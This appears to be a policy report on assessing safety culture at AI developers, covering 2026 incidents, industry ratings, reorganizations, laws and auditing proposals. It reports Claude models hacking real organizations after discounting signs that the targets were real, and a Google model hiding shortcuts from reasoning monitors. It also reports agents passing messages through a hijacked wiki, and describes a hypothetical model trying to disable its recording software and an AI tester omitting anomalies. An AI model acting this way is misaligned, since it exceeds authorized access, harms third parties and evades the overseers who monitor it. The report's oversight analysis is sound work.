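*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week of each other in February 2026 and warned of risks. Former employees know the company from the inside and no longer depend on it for a salary, though some may still own its shares or hold a grudge. A few public resignations can't show whether safety staff leave more often than their colleagues. To find out, a regulator needs departure figures from every research team, and it should also interview people who left quietly.

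To judge how much authority safety staff have, an assessor can list the decisions they opposed in the past year and find out what happened to each. If the staff opposed none, they may have had no reason to object or may have learned that objecting was pointless.

The number of concerns that employees raise is as ambiguous at an AI developer as it was at the Palisades nuclear plant. A regulator can learn more from how the concerns ended. When a manager marks a case "resolved", the company may have fixed the problem, explained convincingly why there wasn't one, or waited until the employee gave up, and the employee will usually know which of these happened.

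A company with no retaliation claims may still be punishing people who raise concerns, because filing a claim is risky and many victims won't. A regulator could instead compare the later careers of everyone who raised a serious concern with those of similar colleagues. Suppose 12 people raised concerns and five of them lost their leading role on a project within a year, compared with one in ten similar colleagues. Five or more losses would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. This would justify investigating all five cases, though it wouldn't prove retaliation in any single one.

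The size of an executive's safety bonus matters less than what a delay would cost the executive. Suppose an executive can earn $200,000 for meeting safety goals and owns $50 million of the company's shares. If a late release lowers the share price by 2 percent, the executive loses $1 million, five times the bonus. An assessor should also ask whether the board has ever withheld the bonus. If the board paid it in full after a serious incident, the bonus is probably just part of the salary.

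### Four incidents at Anthropic

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had given the models fictional targets, but the environment of an outside testing partner had a connection to the real internet by mistake. In September Anthropic published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which contains evidence of weak controls:

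- Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had overlooked a group of runs that also had internet access.
- All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner.
- Anthropic's audits before release had not warned it of misbehavior this serious, although it had reported milder forms in earlier models.

An assessor would treat the last item as a repeat problem and ask what Anthropic did after it saw the milder forms.

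The same analysis also contains signs that Anthropic was willing to look for its own problems. The company widened its search to about 481 million records, notified the affected organizations and published the full record of the most serious incident. It agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators. It also withdrew its July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures in which the models apparently mistook real targets for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that the models discounted evidence that the targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

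That correction is the best evidence of good culture in the case, because the first explanation made Anthropic's product look better. But Anthropic also had some self-interest in the correction, since it cites the incidents to support its public call to pace AI development.

McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that Anthropic went back through its records after OpenAI disclosed that one of its test agents had entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nuclear assessors look for a readiness to learn from other companies' incidents, among other traits. But the reason for the search also means that Anthropic's ordinary monitoring had not revealed the intrusions.

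An outside investigator should be careful about relying on the wider search, in which Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged. In a separate test, monitors that read the models' reasoning missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. The search found all four known incidents, but it could have missed others for similar reasons. Investigators could check by examining a random sample of records with a different method. They should also ask about less serious cases, because Anthropic said only that it had found no others of similar or worse severity.

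### Whether disclosure is a good sign

Counting disclosed incidents can make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents in a year, finds 8 and discloses them all. Another has 20, finds 4 and discloses 2. Judged by disclosures, the first developer appears to have four times as many incidents as the second, when it has half as many.

The absence of disclosed incidents therefore does not show that a developer is safe. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages about their tasks, and OpenAI apparently knew of this for many months without disclosing it. If that is right, an assessor would want to know who at OpenAI decided not to disclose it and why.

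Companies can also disclose for reasons that have little to do with safety. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who mocked the July announcement as a boast that Anthropic had outdone OpenAI. Marketing is a poor explanation for the September report, in which Anthropic admitted that its audits had failed. But a company may disclose because it expects the facts to come out anyway, and the organizations that Claude entered might have discovered the intrusions themselves. In another case, outsiders published first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests of a Claude model.

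Anthropic's disclosure is thus evidence of weak controls at the time of the incidents and of some good habits in the searching, correcting and repairing that followed. That later work shows more about the culture than the incidents do. Anthropic says it has since increased its monitoring and set requirements for testing partners. A regulator should check that these measures work before giving credit for them.

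### Google's training error

A disclosure is better evidence of candor when nobody outside the company could have discovered the facts. Google made such a disclosure in October 2026. AI models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google had accidentally subjected this reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts.

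By the end of the run, the model mentioned shortcuts 61 percent less often, but it was still taking them. According to a passage from Google's safety report that Cheng quotes, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without the error, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

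Google's staff measured the effect of the mistake, compared the affected run with one that lacked it, and published the result as a warning against penalizing what models write in their reasoning. These are good signs, but the run was small and not part of any production model, so Google risked little by admitting the mistake. An assessor would ask how long it went unnoticed, whether it had happened before, and whether anyone had checked the production models for it.

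### What outside ratings add

Two published ratings compare AI developers, mainly using public documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have received 54 percent.

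*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the widest gap between common and best practice in governance, where the median score was 20 percent and the best combined score was 75 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. The governance category also includes risk culture, where scores were low. Companies could improve their governance without new science, because other industries have long had auditors and risk officers.

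The researchers acknowledged that they scored only whether a commitment was present, not its quality or whether the company kept it, and that scoring involved judgment. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. A regulator could ask those companies for the internal discussions behind the changes.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, covers more than written policies. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. They relied mostly on public evidence and a survey of the companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reported that Anthropic scored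 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The highest grade for governance was a B, and four companies failed.

Those three companies scored 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The small increases may not mean much, because the institute changed the set of indicators between editions.

Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, and three of those four (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) received an overall F. Their practices may be poor, or the reviewers may have known less about them. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so an open company will tend to score better than a secretive one with the same internal practices.

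A company can also lead a ranking without being safe enough. Anthropic came first in both ratings, yet in November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed a statement criticizing the risks it was taking. The Center for AI Safety led the statement and reported it in its own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatures are not evidence about Anthropic's culture, but the critics may be right even if Anthropic's competitors are worse. A regulator could sensibly use the ratings to choose its first questions. For example, it could ask a company that scored zero for internal audit who checks that staff follow its framework.

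### Five indicators at an invented developer

Suppose the tester who saw a model try to switch off its recording software in four of 200 runs works for a developer called Arden, which released the model that Thursday as planned. Six months later, a regulator with access to Arden's records collects five figures for the past year.

| Indicator | Figure | Reassuring reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|---|
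| Releases | Arden delayed two of six, each by less than a week | Safety staff can delay a launch | The delays were too short to fix anything |
| Testing time | It fell from 30 days to 12 over three models | Automation made testing faster | Managers cut tests to meet launch dates |
| Near misses | Reports rose from 20 to 60; 15 concern an isolation fault that Arden had recorded as fixed | Staff report more freely | The same fault keeps returning |
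| Safety staff | Six of 30 left, or 20 percent, against 12 percent of other researchers | Six people happened to get better offers | Safety staff have lost influence |
| Concerns | Staff raised 25; managers closed them all, half within five days | Managers respond quickly | Managers close cases without acting |

The departures are the weakest evidence, because six or more of the 30 safety staff would leave in about one year in seven even if they were no more likely to leave than other researchers. The 15 repeat reports are the strongest evidence. If staff had become more willing to report problems, that could explain why there are more reports, but not why a fault came back after Arden had recorded it as fixed.

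None of this justifies a penalty. Among American nuclear plants with many warning signs, more than half did not move to closer oversight the following year, and nobody has measured the false-alarm rate for AI developers. But the figures do justify a short visit by two or three assessors, at least one of whom has run tests of this kind. They could:

1. **Trace the Thursday release.** They would read the messages sent between the tester's report and the launch, then ask the tester and the manager separately what result would have stopped it.
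2. **Compare planned and completed tests.** If the 12-day program covered everything in the 30-day one, automation probably explains the change.
3. **Examine the repeat reports.** They would find out whether anyone had looked for the cause of the isolation fault or had only corrected each instance.
4. **Read all 25 concerns.** A random sample could miss a few that managers had dismissed without an answer.
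5. **Interview the six people who left.** The assessors would also ask how many of the departures managers had tried to prevent.

Suppose they find that Arden completed every planned test and that most employees were satisfied with the answers to their concerns, but that nobody investigated the four runs and no team is responsible for the network that isolates test systems. The regulator could then ask Arden to investigate the runs and put someone in charge of the network. It could return in three months to check whether the fault had recurred.

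If the assessors instead find that managers dropped tests after setting the launch date, and that employees who objected lost their projects, the regulator should investigate possible retaliation and begin a full assessment of the company's culture.

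## Keeping a judgment current as an AI developer grows and reorganizes

An assessment describes a company as it was when the assessors visited. Suppose they found that Arden had completed its planned tests and that most of its 1,000 employees were satisfied with the answers to their concerns. A year later, Arden has 1,800 employees and a new head of safety, and it uses a newer model to run most of its tests. The finding about concerns now covers at most 56 percent of the workforce, and the finding about tests may no longer apply.

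The NRC needed two years of findings to open a cross-cutting issue. That delay matters less at a plant whose equipment and procedures seldom change than at an AI developer, which changes much faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites customers' dislike of three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus model to explain the company's slower growth in a single quarter of 2026.

### How quickly a survey goes out of date

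The most direct evidence comes from chemical plants. In *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, Bergman, Payne and colleagues compared a 2007 survey at 42 sites of one manufacturer with more than 14,000 incident records from the two years before and after it. After they allowed for other differences between the sites, such as how risky their processes were, survey scores accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in the more serious incidents over the following month, and about 1 percent over four months. The scores weakly predicted incidents with minor damage for the full two years, but did not usefully predict near misses.

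The researchers who studied the 42 sites recommended surveys at least every quarter. *Interdisciplinary collaborations facilitate safety climate research*, a later review by Bergman and Payne (2018), advised only that companies survey more than once a year. The looser advice is easier to defend, because the earlier study made dozens of comparisons and chance could have produced part of the pattern. Even the more serious incidents in that study were not catastrophes. Surveys also measure safety climate, which probably changes faster than the underlying assumptions. Nobody has measured how long a survey stays useful at an AI developer.

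Rapid hiring may also make a company's average score less informative. *The influence of organizational tenure on safety climate strength* (Beus, Bergman and Payne, 2010) covered 80 sites of a chemical company. Employees gave more similar answers about safety at sites where they had worked longer on average. This simple link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, risk and the average score. A curved link remained, with agreement rising faster at sites where average tenure was already long.

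Long-serving staff can share a bad habit, so their agreement doesn't show that the culture is good. The study also provides little evidence about a company where most people arrived recently, because average tenure at these sites was 8.6 years. But it does give assessors a reason to report newcomers' answers separately.

### How many employees would be new

Headcounts from two dates give the minimum share of staff who joined between them. If a company grew from 85 people to 300, at least 215 of the 300 are new, and more if anyone left. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported growth of this kind at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023. In March 2026, OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Tetley (2026). The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of the earlier staff left.

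| Company and period | Start | End | New staff, if nobody left | New staff, if a tenth left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 85 | 300 | 72% | 75% |
| OpenAI, from February 2023 | 375 | 770 | 51% | 56% |
| OpenAI, from March 2026 (planned) | 4,500 | 8,000 | 44% | 49% |

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). At least 94 percent of them had therefore joined since the company had 300. If its headcount grew at a steady rate, it nearly tripled each year, and about 64 percent of the staff joined in the 12 months before that date. Growth was probably uneven, but a regulator could get the exact share from payroll records.

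These shares limit what we can learn from an old survey. Suppose 90 percent of Arden's original 1,000 employees said they would stop work over an unexplained test result. If all 1,000 stayed and none changed their minds, the figure for today's 1,800 could be anywhere from 50 to 94 percent, depending on how the 800 newcomers would answer.

Company-wide counts of newcomers can be misleading, because a developer may hire hundreds of salespeople while the group that decides on releases stays the same. Assessors should count newcomers separately for researchers, safety staff and senior managers.

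### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since 2024:

- **May 2024.** OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to make AI smarter than people safe. Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, wrote on leaving that safety culture had taken a back seat to products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do.
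- **Early 2026.** OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, set up in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company confirmed the reassignments, as Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported.
- **July 2026.** Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and the safety teams began reporting to a vice president in charge of both research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader once before in the previous two years.
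- **End of July 2026.** The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams.

OpenAI disputes the last report. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and added that the leaders for each risk all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that biological and cyber risks have separate leaders. Constantin takes this to mean that no single team has a full view of the risks any more, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does.

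It would be more useful for an assessor to ask who can object when a model is moderately dangerous in two areas but doesn't cross the limit in either than to decide whether the team still exists. Putting safety under a research leader could give safety staff earlier influence over how OpenAI trains its models, or could make them answer to someone whose main goal is a better model. The assessor could compare the objections safety staff raised in the six months before the change with those raised in the six months after, and what happened to each.

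In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. They published a letter to the company's leaders and said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

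Both statements could be true, because a company can have good grounds for a dismissal that still frightens the people who remain. The researchers can testify to what happened to them, but their claim about their colleagues is a prediction. Assessors could test it by interviewing the remaining safety staff in private and checking whether they raised fewer concerns after the dismissals.

### Changes of ownership and control

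OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured its business in 2025 (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). In Schein's model a mission statement is a stated value, so the change is a reason to ask questions but doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI works differently.

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* mentions the new ownership only in passing, and the change of owner alone doesn't show whether xAI's safety work improved or suffered. Britain's license condition 36 would have required a nuclear company to analyze how a merger would affect safety, and to wait for the regulator's agreement, before going ahead. An assessor who came to xAI after the takeover would have to work out who could delay a release before it and who can now.

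Anthropic, which listed its shares on the stock market on November 19, 2026, has published details of its new structure. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

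This structure could protect a decision to delay a release from impatient shareholders. Mowshowitz is less confident. He argues that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which looks to him more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He also thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. But a document written for investors is poor evidence of how managers behave, and the listing is too recent to have shown its effects. Assessors could start by comparing how managers discuss delays in the months before and after the listing.

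### When AI systems do the work

Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the company's October filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but an increase this large is unlikely to be a measurement error. Mowshowitz sees the use of AI to build better AI as the core of the company's business plan.

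Human supervision gets harder as the volume of code grows. If engineers read everything they contributed and spent the same total time reading as in 2024, they would now have 80 seconds for an amount of code that once got an hour. They can use AI to help review it, and much of the code may be harmless. But *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with AI agents.

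A questioning attitude is harder to assess when AI agents do the testing. At Arden, a human tester noticed the four runs in which the model tried to switch off its recording software. Suppose an AI agent now runs the tests and leaves those four runs out of its summary as noise. The tester may be as curious as ever, and would say so in an interview, but wouldn't know about the runs and so couldn't question them.

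It isn't clear that an AI agent can have an attitude. An assessor can still test whether it does what a careful person would do, and then examine the people around it:

1. **Read the agents' instructions.** Managers' priorities show in which results they require an agent to report and which must stop the work.
2. **Plant some anomalies.** The assessor adds 20 unexplained results to copies of old test records and counts how many the agents report.
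3. **Follow the warnings.** If the agents report 15 of the 20, the assessor checks how many of the 15 a person investigates.
4. **Test the reviewers.** The assessor puts known faults into a safe copy of the code and records how many the reviewers catch and how long they spend.

The assessor can repeat the second step hundreds of times under the same conditions, which is an advantage over interviews. But a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Copies of one model are also likely to share the same blind spots, so agreement among a thousand copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people.

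The result also goes out of date when the developer replaces the AI models that do its internal work. Replacing the model that runs Arden's tests is like replacing a whole department overnight, and headcount figures wouldn't show the change. Employees' culture still matters because people still decide what the agents work on and whether to release the product. But an assessment that covers only employees would miss a growing part of how the company notices problems.

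### Deciding when to look again

A regulator could keep its judgment current in several ways.

| Remedy | What it would catch | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and review of organizational changes | Lost expertise or authority, before it happens | Delays to reorganizations | Companies can split a large change into small ones |
| Short, frequent surveys | Sudden changes in what staff say | Employees' time | Managers can press for good scores |
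| Resident inspectors | Changes in daily work | Skilled staff at every developer | Inspectors may come to share the company's assumptions |
| Reassessment after set events | Effects of a merger or a leader's departure | Unpredictable workload for the regulator | Slow decline sets off no trigger |

Advance notice would have been useful when OpenAI divided up its preparedness work, because the company would have had to explain beforehand who would consider the risks together, instead of answering a newspaper report afterward. The British minimum of 20 working days would be a noticeable delay for an AI developer, though many projects take much longer. The regulator should require notice only for changes that affect safety staff, release decisions or the control of test systems, so that it doesn't have to read notices about unrelated changes such as new sales teams.

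Regular surveys take little staff time. If all 5,300 of Anthropic's employees spent ten minutes on a survey every three months, they would use about 3,500 hours a year, roughly the working time of two people. The company could instead survey a different fourth of its staff each time. If 60 percent of them answered, random error would be about 3.5 percentage points, though people who don't answer may differ from those who do. The company would still need to survey everyone in small groups, such as a safety team of 30, each time.

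Resident inspectors would see the most, but regulators would struggle to find people who understand both AI research and organizations. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw warning signs but didn't understand them. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators would mainly examine risks from the company's models, but they could also record who attends release meetings and whose objections get an answer.

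Reassessing only after set events takes the least work in a quiet year. But in 2026, OpenAI would have triggered a reassessment at least four times in about eight months: when it disbanded the mission alignment team, when Heidecke's departure became known, when it divided the preparedness work, and when it fired the three researchers. Full assessments after each event would overlap. Two assessors could instead spend a few days examining what had changed, and call for a full assessment only if they found that safety staff had lost influence or become afraid to speak.

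The most practical approach is probably to combine a quarterly survey, advance notice of major changes and short visits after set events. The regulator could also state in each judgment what would make it lapse. For Arden, this might be the head of safety leaving, a third of researchers being new, or a change in the model that runs the tests. The one-third limit would be arbitrary, and any such list could discourage useful changes. To avoid another visit, Arden might keep an ineffective head of safety or delay switching to a model that finds more faults.

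## Laws and proposals for outside assessment of AI developers' risk culture

A regulator that wanted to revisit Arden whenever its head of safety left would first need a right to visit. As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, California or New York expressly requires an AI developer to let outsiders assess its culture. The closest equivalent is a voluntary European code of practice.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Who can check |
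|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use; signing is voluntary | Risk culture, by name | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Incident reports and protection for some whistleblowers | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Incident reports | The attorney general and a new state office |
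| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on December 31 | Technical controls, audits and board oversight | Auditors the companies hire |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Measure 8.3 of its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them. The code offers seven examples of what would indicate such a culture:

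- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Incentives and independence discourage staff who assess risks from taking excessive ones or shading their results.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
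- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.
- The company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

Four of the seven items on the list are about speaking up. None is about whether staff look for problems that nobody has reported yet, which was the failing at Davis-Besse. A developer could satisfy all seven even if its testers dismissed strange results as noise.

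In 2004 the NRC's commissioners refused to let the agency survey licensees' staff, but the NRC never stopped licensees from running their own surveys. The European code also leaves the survey to the company, so its survey indicator differs less from American nuclear practice than it seems. It is new, however, for an official code to treat survey results as evidence about companies that have given the regulator no particular cause for concern.

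But the code counts a survey only when the result is favorable. It sets no minimum response rate, and a company with a bad result can point to other indicators instead. A company-wide average can also hide a problem in one department. Suppose that 90 percent of Arden's 1,800 employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. The other 180 could all be researchers, which would be 45 percent of the company's 400 researchers. The AI Office would need the results and response rates for each department.

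Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the culture measure, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but it can show compliance by other means and has promised nothing about culture.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act describes access to documents and models, but not private staff interviews or attendance at meetings, which nuclear and bank assessors use to check survey results. The AI Office does run a whistleblower channel, and complaints made through it could show that a company's survey was misleading.

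### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

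The law also forbids retaliation against certain employees who warn the authorities or a manager able to act about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report, send monthly updates to those who report, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

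SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester at Arden would qualify. A network engineer who noticed that the test systems were poorly isolated might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Arden would probably not have to report the four runs in which its model tried to switch off the recording software. California's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and there are signs of a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state would therefore learn of the runs only if somebody at Arden chose to report them.

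From 2027 California will publish yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblowers' reports, but these will be anonymized, so readers won't be able to tell which company's staff are complaining. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how the state is carrying out the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on the state's general labor law. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, and its examiners know how to find out who made a decision and why, but the act does not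 direct the new office to examine culture.

Congress may override both laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI published a plan in June 2026 that would write state rules, including these two, into federal law and then bar states from adopting their own. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would also displace the two laws. It would let any member of the public report an incident in confidence, but it contains no protection for employees who do so.

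### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

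1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

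The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms in similar words.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines the companies agreed to. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor had reviewed any documents.

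Neither the four layers nor the deadlines refer to culture. The coming standards will probably leave it out too. They are for controls that monitor models' alignment and keep models from entering other systems unexpectedly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord could still give the board some evidence about culture. If the committee asks how many faults came back after staff had recorded them as fixed, the answer will show something about how the company treats problems.

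### Auditors and the burden of proof

The White House accord calls for auditors to assess whether controls work. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with 48 contributors, proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, with access to governance records and interviews with staff. Some contributors work for organizations that test or certify AI systems, and these organizations would gain business from the proposal.

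The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At the next, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. A culture assessment would need at least the second level, because an auditor who works mainly from the company's own statements will learn little beyond its stated values.

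*Frontier AI Auditing* treats safety culture as one of the slower-changing parts of a company. It recommends that auditors examine culture in depth from time to time, with extra reviews after major changes. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. Culture may not change so slowly at a developer that reorganizes its safety teams several times a year.

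*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) goes further by putting the burden of proof on developers. Before building or releasing a system, a developer would have to show that each kind of risk stayed below a limit set by a regulator. In the paper's example, the chance that AI systems escape human control must be below 1 in 100,000. Developers would support their case with technical evidence about the model and evidence about their organization, which could cover information security, emergency planning and safety culture. Regulators could require culture assessments as part of that evidence.

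Nobody can turn a favorable culture assessment into a probability, so if a developer's technical evidence supports a risk of 1 in 1,000, the assessment can't reduce that to 1 in 100,000. Culture evidence is more useful for deciding how far to trust the technical evidence. A finding that Arden's managers dropped tests to meet launch dates would weaken any safety case that relied on Arden's tests, even if every reported result was accurate.

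### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. This is the first step of the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), his September essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic has committed to this step and has begun working with such evaluators.

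*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a slower pace for the frontier as a whole. Culture is not among the five, but an embedded evaluator would be well placed to notice it. An evaluator on site could hear the argument over a launch, which an inspector arriving afterward would have to reconstruct from messages. The NRC's resident inspectors have a similar advantage.

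Amodei expects good practices to spread partly through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but suspects that some applicants name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. That might mislead other companies about what attracts recruits.

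Critics have attacked both the plan and its source:

- Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.
- Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate". He supports Amodei's positions that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas and that complying with the law should not shield a company from lawsuits.

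Karpf's objection is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules. It is also an argument for making embedded evaluators compulsory, because under a voluntary arrangement the company can choose its evaluators, limit what they see and dismiss them after a critical report.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan had a cool reception outside Anthropic. Its chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may resist. Whitford (2026), in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*, reports that state and federal lawmakers were already proposing outside auditing in August.

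### Who should assess culture

A developer could report on its own culture, pay an auditor to assess it, or let a government assessor in. The table's speed entries are estimates.

| | Self-report | Auditor paid by the company | Government assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the work well, but may never have studied culture | Can combine AI testers with psychologists, though few such firms exist | Strong on weapons and security, probably weak on organizations at first |
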